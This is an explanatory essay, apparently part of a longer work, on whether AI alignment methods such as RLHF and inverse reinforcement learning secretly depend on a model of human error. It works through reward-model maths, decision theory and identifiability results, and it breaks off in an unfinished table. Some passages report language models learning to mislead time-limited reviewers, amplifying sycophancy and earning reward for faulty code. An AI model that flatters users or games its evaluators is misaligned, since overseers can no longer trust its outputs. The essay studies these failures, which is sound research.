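# Alignment methods that claim to avoid modelling human values and errors, and whether they do

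## Why human feedback needs interpretation

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people want. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines alignment as a guarantee that a system's outputs are ones its user intends or prefers, without side effects such as deception or manipulation. Hardly any real task has a formula for what people want, so developers train systems on human feedback instead. People compare two answers, rate a single answer, demonstrate a task or press an off switch, and the system learns from a record of these actions.

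Human feedback is imperfect evidence of what people value, because people sometimes choose in haste, out of habit or without knowing the facts. Anyone who wants to learn values from feedback therefore has to model how people's words and actions depend on their values, beliefs and mistakes. Advocates of many alignment methods hope to avoid this task. Critics reply that the same methods still include it in another form, for instance as an assumed error rate or a choice of whom to trust.

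### Policies, rewards and RLHF

A policy is the rule a person or AI system uses to choose actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the policy is the probability of the model producing each possible response. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Alignment research is concerned with the reward function that captures what people really value. Nobody has access to that function, so developers instead use a reward model, a learned system that predicts how highly people would rate an output. A reward model can predict ratings perfectly and still be wrong about the reward function wherever the ratings are wrong.

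Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of combining these pieces for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers begin with a model trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast corpus. They first fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, usually from human experts. Next, raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt concerns a professor's email about a late assignment, and the rater prefers a polite explanation to the advice to say that one was busy. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make the language model's responses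 score highly under the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

No rater looks at the responses in that last stage. The reward model's scores alone determine what counts as good, so the model's builders have to infer values correctly from raters' choices beforehand.

### The assumed link

Suppose someone walks to a café and finds it closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew the opening hours will conclude that the walker wanted a stroll, while one who assumes the walker didn't know them will conclude that the walker wanted coffee. The observers have the same data and differ only in their assumptions about what produced the walker's behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, who give this example, stress that nobody observes values directly.

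RLHF contains an assumption of the same kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the basic premise of most such methods as a direct relation between the feedback and the reward function, and somebody has to put that relation into mathematical form before learning can begin. The usual form is a conditional probability, written P(feedback | values): the probability that a person would give this feedback if their values were such and such. Bayes' rule then turns the relation around:

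P(values | feedback) = P(feedback | values) × P(values) / P(feedback)

Under Bayes' rule, the credence that a hypothesis about someone's values deserves after the feedback is its earlier credence, multiplied by how probable the feedback would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by how probable the feedback was overall. The earlier credence, P(values), is called the prior, and P(feedback | values) is called the likelihood. The likelihood has to include an error model, which is an account of when and how human choices or judgements depart from the person's values or from the truth. The rule can't be applied without a likelihood, and a wrong likelihood can produce a confident wrong answer. For example, if a reviewer always picks the worse of two programs, someone who knows this can tell which program is better from every choice, but someone who assumes the reviewer picks the better program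 will be wrong every time. Researchers have also proved, more generally, that even a complete record of a person's behaviour does not determine their values without some assumption about their errors.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how widely one particular likelihood applies. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the probability of each option is proportional to

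exp(β × reward of the option)

where β is a number for how reliably the person picks what is best. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost never errs. Comparisons fit the pattern directly, with two options on the table. A demonstration counts as a choice among all the things the demonstrator could have done, and switching a robot off counts as a choice between that and letting it carry on. The scheme makes very different kinds of feedback comparable, though at the cost of an extra assumption in the harder cases. When the options are only implicit, as Jeon and colleagues point out, the designer may get the set wrong and infer the wrong reward as a result.

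### One reviewer and two readings

A reviewer repeatedly compares two programs, A and B, written for the same job, and prefers A 80% of the time. What does this show about which program is better?

The standard treatment supposes that the reviewer perceives the true reward of each program plus some random noise, and picks whichever total is higher. Zeng and colleagues set out the derivation. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, their difference follows the standard logistic distribution, and the probability that A wins is

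P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to fit most reward models. It implies that the odds of A winning equal exp(r_A − r_B). Here the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so A's reward exceeds B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. Only the difference has any meaning, since adding ten to both rewards would leave every prediction as it was.

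The figure of 1.39 depends on the noise distribution. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model, one of several alternatives that *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) lists. With a standard normal distribution, the same 80% corresponds to a gap of about 0.84. The figure also depends on β, because the comparisons determine only β times the gap. With the original noise distribution and β = 2, the gap is 0.69. These choices change the size of A's lead, but as long as the noise favours neither program, the one that wins 80% of the time is still the better one.

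Now suppose A has a flaw the reviewer cannot see. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. Someone asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside one safe folder, and the function it wrote checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. The code looks sensible, but a user can defeat the check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way. Say A leads by 1.39 on everything the reviewer can see, but a flaw like this lowers its true reward by 2. The true gap is then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so B is the better program. The reviewer still picks A 80% of the time, because they respond only to what they can see.

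| Hypothesis | True reward of A minus B | Predicted share of wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees everything, A is better | 1.39 | 80% |
| Reviewer misses a flaw worth 2, B is better | −0.61 | 80% |
| Reviewer sees everything, B is better | −0.61 | 35% |

A hundred comparisons with 80 wins for A are enough to dismiss the third hypothesis, which makes that record less probable than the other two do by a factor of more than a billion billion. The same comparisons cannot distinguish between the first two hypotheses. Both give every possible sequence of verdicts the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at their prior value. Someone who began at nine to one in favour of a reviewer who sees everything would still hold those odds afterwards. Going from a hundred comparisons to ten thousand shrinks the standard error on the apparent gap from about 0.25 to 0.025, but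 that gap is the sum of the true gap and the hidden cost. The true gap is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely without an assumption about what the reviewer can see.

Other evidence could decide the matter. For example, an engineer might run A on an awkward file name, or a specialist might spend a day on the code. These checks would provide information about the flaw and the reviewer's blind spot that no number of further verdicts from the same reviewer would supply.

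Hidden flaws of this sort are common. McAleese and colleagues had contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes per example, but caught far fewer of the bugs than AI critics did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that reviewers with limited time approved more of a model's wrong programs after RLHF than before it. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes where this could lead, using a hypothetical case in which evaluators keep passing code with subtle faults. Training then recovers a reward something like "produce changes that get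 deployed" rather than "produce changes that do what people want".

### Random and systematic error

Under the two readings of the 80%, the reviewer makes different kinds of error. Random errors vary in direction and cancel out over many judgements, but systematic errors recur in the same direction, so more data of the same kind does not average them out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how raters who label under stress could bias a reward model. If a fraction f of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress raises the probability of choosing a certain style of answer by δ, then pooling all the labels shifts the overall preference for that style by f × δ, however many labels there are. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a style that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%, which corresponds to a reward advantage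 of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. The reinforcement learning stage can magnify this advantage. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of a response in that style against an otherwise equal one by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. At a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. The figures are illustrative, and whether stress has any such effect on preference labels is an open question, but the arithmetic holds for a steady bias from any source.

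Other biases are better documented. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common faults of preference data. Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false, has had the closest mathematical study. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that if raters favour agreement strongly enough, the learned reward does too, even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly. The paper also took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring response out of many made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts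 and less frequent on the rest. The experiment measured reward models, not raters, so part of the preference for agreement may come from models that fail to identify the correct answer.

Automatic checks used in place of human feedback also make systematic errors. Many developers now reward a model for code that passes a suite of tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that such suites accept the same wrong programs every time they appear. An audit of the wrongly rewarded programs confirmed that about 48% were faulty.

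One reply is that statisticians can model systematic error as well as random error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers the view that separate parameters for each rater or item could in principle capture any structure in the inconsistencies. This can help when raters have different blind spots, because the differences between raters carry information. But adding a term for the hidden flaw to the model of the code reviewer would not reveal the flaw's size, since the comparisons are equally compatible with every value of that term. Estimating a more detailed model of error requires more informative evidence or stronger assumptions.

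### Methods that might avoid specifying the link

Several families of methods are meant to learn what people want, or at least to act well, without fully specifying P(feedback | values).

- Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and its appeal, as Steinhardt and Evans note, is that any record of what people do could serve as data.
- Learning from comparisons asks people only which of two outputs is better, and spares them from having to state or demonstrate what they value.
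- Reward uncertainty keeps an AI system unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to ask or to accept correction instead of acting on one mistaken estimate.
- Ensembles consist of several separately trained reward models, whose disagreement serves as a warning that their scores are unreliable.
- Debate has AI systems argue against each other before a judge, the person or model whose verdict decides which output to accept, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer; it belongs to scalable oversight, the methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot fully evaluate themselves.
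- Weak supervision trains a capable model on the flawed labels of a less capable supervisor, in the expectation that the model will pick up the intended task and leave the flaws behind.
- AI evaluators take over the rating of outputs from people, often under written principles, so that training no longer depends on each rater's lapses.
- Direct questioning of a pretrained language model, an approach that Dragan calls promising, draws on what the model has already absorbed from human writing about what people care about.

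## The argument stated, and what "equivalent" and "coherent" mean in it

We call the critics' objection to these methods the hidden-model argument. The methods are meant to avoid the task of specifying how people's words and actions depend on their values, beliefs and mistakes, which we call the modelling problem, or M for short.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A method promises some result, such as an AI system that writes the programs people want, without a solution to M.
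2. The method delivers this result only if some condition C holds.
3. Establishing C takes a solution to M, or to a problem at least as hard.
4. So the method saves nothing.

Suppose a software company no longer trusts the reviewer who preferred the flawed program, so it appoints five reviewers and ships whichever program the majority prefers. The manager thinks nobody has to study each reviewer's mistakes, because the others will outvote whoever is wrong. If each reviewer picks the worse program 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority picks it only about 6% of the time. But if all five overlook the same flaws, the majority does no better than one reviewer. A critic will ask how the manager could know which case applies without knowing what the reviewers tend to miss.

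### Objections to the premises

The promise is the easiest part to dispute, because critics may be refuting a claim to avoid M entirely when advocates claim less. The manager might say only that five reviewers will do better than one, which doesn't require their errors to be independent. Other advocates promise only that their method will use fewer hours of an expert's time, or that it will catch gross failures but not subtler ones.

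The claim that a method works *only if* C holds can also be too strong, because a proof that the method works may assume more than the method needs. In an example from a different problem, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can recover how an environment works from a capable agent's choices, provided the agent never falls too far short of the best possible performance on any goal in a large set. They then trained agents in a small artificial environment. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the condition, but the average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the goals got longer at about the rate the theorem would predict.

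The demand that someone *establish* C raises a separate difficulty, because the panel will do well if the reviewers' errors are independent, whether or not the manager knows they are. A critic can fairly reply that people who deploy a powerful AI system need grounds for confidence beforehand, though this reply has less force where mistakes are minor and reversible. The manager might also get such grounds without solving M. For example, a specialist could spend a day on each of 400 randomly selected verdicts, which would give the panel's error rate to within about five percentage points without any theory of why the reviewers err. The audit would miss flaws that specialists also miss, so a smaller question about human error remains.

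Finally, a method might save effort even if C is as hard to establish as M. The company may have already answered C in earlier work, or it may be able to answer it once and reuse the answer for a thousand programs. Replacing one problem with another often helps, and computer scientists have a precise account of when it does.

### Reductions, and reductions that go the wrong way

A reduction is a way of solving one problem by using a solution to another. *Reductions between Problems*, a chapter of university lecture notes, defines a Turing reduction from problem A to problem B as a program that solves A and can use answers to questions about B, where the work of finding those answers isn't counted. For example, multiplication reduces to addition because a machine that can only add can multiply 6 by 7 by adding six sevens. When A reduces to B, A is no harder than B.

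The direction of the reduction matters for the hidden-model argument. To show that C is at least as hard to establish as M, a critic has to reduce M to C, by showing that anyone given the answers to questions about C could work out how people's judgements relate to their values. It is much easier to show the reverse, that anyone who had solved M would know whether C held. For example, a manager with a full account of what every reviewer misses would know whether the panel is reliable. But this shows only that C is no harder than M, which is no objection to the panel. The reduction the critic needs fails here, because learning that the panel is right 94% of the time does not reveal what the reviewers overlook.

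David Chapman, in *Wrong-way reductions*, a chapter of the online book *Meaningness*, describes a fallacy in which someone replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder, and takes it on faith that the harder one has a solution. A reduction in the right direction leaves only easy work. For example, someone travelling from rural California to Athens, Georgia can fly from San Francisco to Atlanta, which leaves only the trips to and from the airports. Similarly, finding the least common multiple of 12 and 18 reduces to finding their greatest common divisor, 6, and dividing it into 12 × 18 to get 36. By contrast, someone who tries to work out which team will win a match by predicting each team's exact score has reduced the problem in the wrong direction. The scores would settle the question, but they are harder to predict than the winner. Chapman distinguishes honest mistakes about which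 problem is easier from motivated reductions, where people know the new problem is harder but adopt it anyway because it looks cleaner.

Critics who see wrong-way reductions in alignment methods will sometimes be right, but the demand for a solution to M is open to the same charge. A company choosing between two programs needs to know only which is better. A complete account of its reviewers' values, beliefs and mistakes would answer that question, but the choice requires far less.

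### Translations that do all the work

A reduction can also be empty because the translation between the two problems already contains the whole solution. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates this with an argument some philosophers have made about waterfalls. The water at Niagara Falls begins in one of a huge number of physical states and ends in another, and if the laws of physics are reversible, no two starting states lead to the same end state. One can therefore label each starting state as a chess position and its end state as a good move in that position, and claim that the waterfall is playing chess.

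Aaronson points out that to choose a move this way, someone would have to convert the position on the board into a state of the water, let the water fall, and convert the result back into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any program able to do these conversions would be solving the chess problem itself. More exactly, he conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and needs about the same time and memory.

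Complexity theorists had to deal with this when they defined the hardest problems among those a computer can solve quickly. A problem counts as hardest if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. If any fast program may do the translating, it can solve the original problem itself, so every problem in the class would count as hardest. They therefore restricted the translating program, for instance to so little memory that it can't store its own input. Aaronson concludes more generally that a claim of equivalence has content only if the translation is too weak to solve the problems by itself.

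The verdicts of a reviewer who always picks the worse of two programs are like the waterfall, because they are useless without the instruction to reverse them. That instruction is a solution to M. An advocate who says that feedback "already contains" people's values is making a waterfall argument if getting the values out requires a decoder built from prior knowledge of human error. Critics can make the same mistake. If they need a complete theory of human error to get from C to M, they have not shown that C is hard, since the theory would have solved M without C.

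### Four senses of "equivalent"

The hidden-model argument is easy to overstate because "equivalent" can mean several things.

Two problems are equivalent in information if the answer to either one determines the answer to the other. A whole number and the list of its prime factors are equivalent in this sense, since each determines the other.

Multiplication and factoring are not equivalent in computation. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n² steps. Factoring an n-digit number with the number field sieve, the standard method for large numbers, takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Aaronson notes that much of the encryption on the internet relies on this gap.

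Problems may also call for the same data, or for different data. More of the reviewer's verdicts will answer "Which program will the reviewer prefer?" but not necessarily "Which program is better?" How much data a problem needs also depends on how many answers are under consideration. Aaronson presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant about a learner who chooses among a finite set H of possible rules for sorting cases into two classes. The learner looks for any rule that fits all the examples so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule will be right on at least a share 1 − ε of future cases, provided the number of examples is at least

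(1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)

where |H| is the number of rules in the set. For a million rules, an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, 369 examples are enough. For 2¹⁰⁰ rules, which is more than a thousand billion billion billion, the figure rises only to 1,479. The theorem requires that the examples carry correct labels, that one of the rules is the true one, and that future cases come from the same source as the examples. Ratings from people who miss flaws break the requirement of correct labels.

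Lastly, the solutions to two problems may be equally hard to check. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find. One awkward file name is enough to expose the faulty folder check in the program that ChatGPT wrote, although thinking of that name may take some insight. It is harder to say what would expose an error in a complete account of someone's values, because there is no independent record of those values to compare it with.

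The conclusion that a method "saves nothing" follows only if the two problems are equivalent in the computation, data or checking effort they require. Equivalence in information isn't enough, because one problem could still take far less of these resources to solve.

### Ignoring a problem, restating it and hiding it

A critic can also object that a method does not address the problem at all. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this complaint in 2022 about much of the alignment field. He was concerned with what he called the sharp left turn, rather than with M. The sharp left turn is a point at which an AI system's abilities extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. Soares discussed a series of research plans through imagined conversations with their proponents, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. Overall, he predicted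 "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

Soares makes several different complaints in these conversations. He thinks a plan to train truthful AI systems amounts to "Wouldn't it be nice if the tricky problems were solved", because it doesn't explain how to make truthfulness survive the sharp left turn. He thinks a plan to train one system to report what another knows mostly assumes the problem away, by supposing that abilities will grow gradually through training. He sees Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into narrow services as an attempt to go around the problem. He is glad that some people are looking for ways around it, and objects mainly that so few are working on it directly.

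The hidden-model argument claims that a plan depends on an answer to a problem, and that its proponents haven't noticed this or haven't said so. This is nearly the opposite of complaining that the plan ignores the problem, which one can test by reading the plan and looking for a part that deals with it. The argument also differs from pointing out that a plan restates its goal. If the manager proposed to hire reviewers who never miss flaws, condition C would be the desired result reworded, and anyone could see without an argument about reductions that all the work remained to be done. The hidden-model argument is most useful where C sounds like a modest technical assumption and it takes work to show that it isn't.

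Soares's reply to Drexler has this more interesting form. He argues that services narrow enough to be safe will probably be too weak to matter, and that if the services are strong enough to matter, one of them will contain the whole alignment problem. This is a hidden-model argument about a different M. It depends on the claim that no service could be both narrow enough to be safe and strong enough to matter, so someone who rejects that claim can accept the logic and still keep Drexler's proposal.

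### "If it is coherent": Wald's theorem

A careful critic may claim only that a method must contain an answer to M *if it is coherent*. One definition is that a method is coherent if no other method would do at least as well whatever the facts are, and better in some case. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem connects this property with having a prior. Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2015) presents the version for finite sets.

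The theorem assumes a finite list of possible states of the world, a finite list of actions, a numerical loss for each action in each state, and an observation whose probability in each state is known. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible observation, and its risk in a given state is its expected loss in that state. A rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule for a given prior is one with the lowest average risk under that prior. Wald's theorem is that a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

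The two programs from the code review will serve as an example. In one state of the world, A is sound and is better than B by 1.39. In the other, A has a hidden flaw and is worse than B by 0.61. The company can ship A or B, and its loss is how far its choice falls short of the better one. Before the company decides, an engineer runs a test that raises an alarm 90% of the time if A is flawed and 10% of the time if it is sound. There are four rules for deciding which program to ship that don't involve tossing a coin.

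| Rule | Expected loss if A is sound | Expected loss if A is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship A | 0 | 0.61 |
| Always ship B | 1.39 | 0 |
| Ship A unless the alarm sounds | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Ship A only if the alarm sounds | 1.25 | 0.55 |

In either state, doing the opposite of what the test suggests produces nine times the loss of following it, so that rule is inadmissible. None of the other three rules dominates another, and each is best for some range of priors. Always shipping A is best if the prior probability of a flaw is below about 20%, following the test is best between about 20% and about 95%, and always shipping B is best above that.

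We can see why this must be so by plotting each rule as a point, with the loss if A is sound on the horizontal axis and the loss if A is flawed on the vertical. Choosing between rules at random gives points in between, so the available points fill a shape with straight edges and no dents. The admissible rules lie along its lower left edge. Through any point on this edge, we can draw a downward-sloping line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the relative weight of the two states in a prior for which the rule at that point is best.

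The setup included both the probabilities of the alarm and the losses. The theorem gives a prior only once there is a likelihood, and for learning from feedback that likelihood, P(feedback | values), is exactly what M requires. A critic can get around this by treating every combination of values and error model as a separate state. Any admissible way of learning from the reviewers would then act as if it had a prior over those combinations. This result holds, although Wald's theorem needs technical extensions when the number of states is infinite.

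There are also reasons not to insist on admissibility. Rougier points out that someone may know that their rule is inadmissible without knowing any rule that dominates it, and that it isn't wrong to keep using the rule in that case. Statisticians do this regularly. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable, is inadmissible in some standard problems under the usual measure of loss, but it is still the main way to estimate parameters in applied work.

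Others deny that coherence requires anything like maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that none of the results cited for this requirement shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states this supposed link more precisely and proves that it does not hold in general. Wald's theorem is compatible with both posts because it starts from a single number for the loss in every case, so it applies only to someone who has already placed all the outcomes on one scale. It does not apply to people who can't say how much speed they would give up for security.

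### World models in capable agents

"Coherent" can also mean "capable of achieving many different goals". On this reading, the critic's strongest support is a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which gives conditions under which a capable agent must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, the probabilities don't change over time, and the agent observes the state fully. The agent itself is deterministic. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these conditions, with n greater than 1, someone who can ask the agent to pursue various goals and watch what it does can estimate the probability P of any transition from one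 state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, but we don't know this figure. We ask the agent either to press a left button and then have the door open at most k times in fifty attempts, or to press a right button and then have it open more than k times. A capable agent presses right when k is small and switches to left when k reaches about 35. Since 35 out of 50 is 70%, the switch reveals the probability without anyone looking inside the agent. For a door like this, and an agent with a failure rate of 5% on goals with up to a hundred subgoals, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.07.

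The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that these agents need no world model, and that even an optimal one makes choices that place no useful limits on the probabilities. Imperfect agents may also be badly wrong about rare events. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't fully see the state. But if a goal concerns only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind the observations. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents were judged on speed as well as success.

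Many agents may also fail to meet the condition on performance. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that respond only to the current state. They prove that, for any fixed share of the best possible performance, every suboptimal agent of this kind falls below that share on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore look for particular transitions that an agent handles well, and show that its model must be accurate there, to within about 0.02 in the door example. This guarantee is tighter but covers a smaller part of the world. Certifying a transition requires its true probability as an input, so whoever issues the certificate needs some of the knowledge that the agent's model is supposed to contain.

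Agents with a single goal need even less information about their environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal deterministic policy for one reward function, in an environment with n states and m actions, carries n log m bits of information about that environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a complete model of the same environment consists of 1,900 separate probabilities.

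The main limitation of the hidden-model argument is that these models predict only what will happen after each action. If the environment includes a code reviewer, a capable agent may have to predict that the reviewer will choose program A 80% of the time, but that prediction is the same whether or not the reviewer missed a flaw. The method for recovering the model also works only because the person using it already knows which goal the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a known environment and tries to find the goal. They also make clear that the theorem shows the agent's policy contains a model of the environment, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

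### Acting as if one had a prior

Even if a method acts as if it had a prior over values and errors, it doesn't follow that anyone had to write the prior down. The engineer who ships A unless the alarm sounds is acting optimally for any chance of a flaw between about 20% and 95%, so the engineer only needs reason to think that hidden flaws are neither rare nor nearly universal. In this case, describing the engineer as having a prior overstates how much the engineer has to know.

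It also doesn't follow that the prior is a good one. Always shipping A is an admissible rule, so checking it for coherence will not reveal anything wrong with it. But if half of all such programs have a hidden flaw, the rule loses about 0.31 on average, three times as much as following the test. Even very odd behaviour may fit some set of beliefs. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility under some beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one might be able to attribute specific beliefs and a utility function to an agent that picks its actions at random, and that this would obviously not mean the agent had learned anything about the world.

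Some learning methods don't use a numerical prior. With Valiant's theorem, the learner only has to decide which rules to consider, not how probable each is. Aaronson counts this as an advantage over the Bayesian approach, but says the theorem's most serious drawback is that the learner has to assume something about where the cases come from. Whether this is better than assuming a prior depends on which assumption is easier to defend.

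So the condition "if it is coherent" helps the critic less than it seems to, though it does allow a fair question. A company that always ships A is in effect betting that flaws are rare, even if no one there has thought about it, and the critic can ask what that bet is based on. Critics raise the same sort of question when they claim that an AI system's uncertainty about what people want only moves the difficulty into its prior.

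### Four questions for any method

How much the hidden-model argument counts against a particular method depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What must be true for the method to deliver what it promises? The answer should be the weakest condition that will do, since a critic who picks a stronger one will make the method look worse than it is. For the panel of reviewers, the majority must prefer the better program often enough for the company's purposes.
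2. Who supplies it? A prior, an error rate or a choice of judge has to come from somewhere, and its source may have the same blind spots as the people it is meant to correct. The manager supplies the panel, and could easily choose five people with the same training.
3. Can anyone check it, and with what evidence? A specialist's audit would measure how often the panel misses flaws that specialists can find. It would not measure how often everyone misses them.
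4. Is it easier than M? The comparison should be in computation, data or the effort of checking, and a critic who answers no has to show that establishing the condition would also solve M. For flaws that a specialist can find in a day, the panel's error rate is clearly easier to establish than a theory of how its members judge code. For flaws that no available person would recognise, the manager has no such shortcut, and needs some other reason to believe that the panel's verdicts track which program is better.

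## Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of what someone did and infers the reward function that would explain it. If this worked for people in general, nobody would have to write human values down, because a machine could learn them from how people drive, shop and spend their evenings.

Having a machine copy what people do would be simpler than inferring their reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list reasons for wanting the reward function. A machine that has it can outperform the people it learned from and cope with new environments, and a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy. For example, someone who knows that a driver wants to arrive soon and hit nobody can plan a trip to anywhere, rather than only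 repeat the drive to work they watched.

The usual calculation again applies Bayes' rule. In Steinhardt and Evans's account, the likelihood is the product, over all the observed actions, of P(a | s, R), the probability that someone with reward function R would take action a in situation s. IRL algorithms typically compute this probability by assuming either that people always take the best action or that they follow the exponential rule with β that Jeon and colleagues applied to feedback, and either assumption is an error model. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines IRL with learning from preferences.

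### The easy goal inference problem

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed what he called the easy goal inference problem, which removes two possible sources of difficulty in IRL, scarce data and slow computers. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this simplified problem wide open.

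The table is enough to imitate the person perfectly, but a perfect imitator does no better than the person. An AI system meant to design a better city than human planners can must depart from the table, and should do so only where the planners would make mistakes. The table doesn't show which actions are mistakes, and better prediction would not help because the table already predicts everything. Christiano concludes that the error model is the main part of the job, and he doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He accepts, however, that a simple error model can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another.

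Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would carry on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across many imagined circumstances. People reject it because of what they know about addiction, but standard IRL algorithms don't include that knowledge. Asking what Bob's brain is "really" optimising wouldn't help either, because Christiano's best guess at a principled answer is reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by Bob's values.

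### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They take a deterministic policy π and a reward function R with values from −1 to 1. A planner p is the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their biases and limits. So p(R) is a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. As in Christiano's problem, the observer already knows π in full.

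The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function, including R.

A planner that ignores its reward function may look like a cheat. But an observer who wants to exclude it has to say which planners people might have, and that is an error model. In terms of probability,

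P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and the left-hand side is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. The hidden-model argument therefore fits IRL unusually well, because the condition C that the method depends on is P(p), which is the account of human error that M asks for.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the study of milder ambiguities back to the paper that formally introduced IRL in 2000. Some are harmless, such as a constant added to every reward, and others shrink as the observer sees the person act in more environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward function is worse because it can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees. Beliefs raise a similar problem, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of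 an agent's model of the world can be inferred from its behaviour.

### Four readings of a dieter

A woman on a diet walks past the cake in a shop, but eats a cake that a guest leaves on her kitchen table. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three strange pairs, each made up of a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour, that fit any policy, including hers.

The first pair combines a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Together they reproduce π exactly. In this model, the woman is perfectly rational, and she likes leaving cake in the shop as much as she likes cake at home. The second pair negates both parts, so the planner takes the action with the lowest reward and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does.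 The two negations cancel, so the policy is the same, but now she hates everything she does. The third pair combines the planner from the proof with a reward of zero for everything, so she acts by reflex and has no preferences.

| Reading | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
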